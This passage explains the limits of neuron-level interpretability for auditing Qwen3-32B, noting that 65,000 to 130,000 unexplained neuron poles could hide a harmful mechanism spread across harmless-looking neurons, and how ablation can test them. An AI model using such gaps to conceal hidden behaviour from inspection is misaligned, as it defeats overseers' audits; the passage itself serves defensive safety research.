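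Even on Cammarata's figures, researchers could not yet prove that a model contains no harmful mechanism. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million neuron poles, so the 2 to 4 per cent that remain unexplained amount to roughly 65,000 to 130,000. A mechanism could also be spread across neurons that each look harmless. Still, unexplained neurons are easier to investigate than a missing 20 per cent of a faithfulness score, because researchers can list the neurons, record when they are active, and switch them off to see whether a suspicious behaviour goes away.
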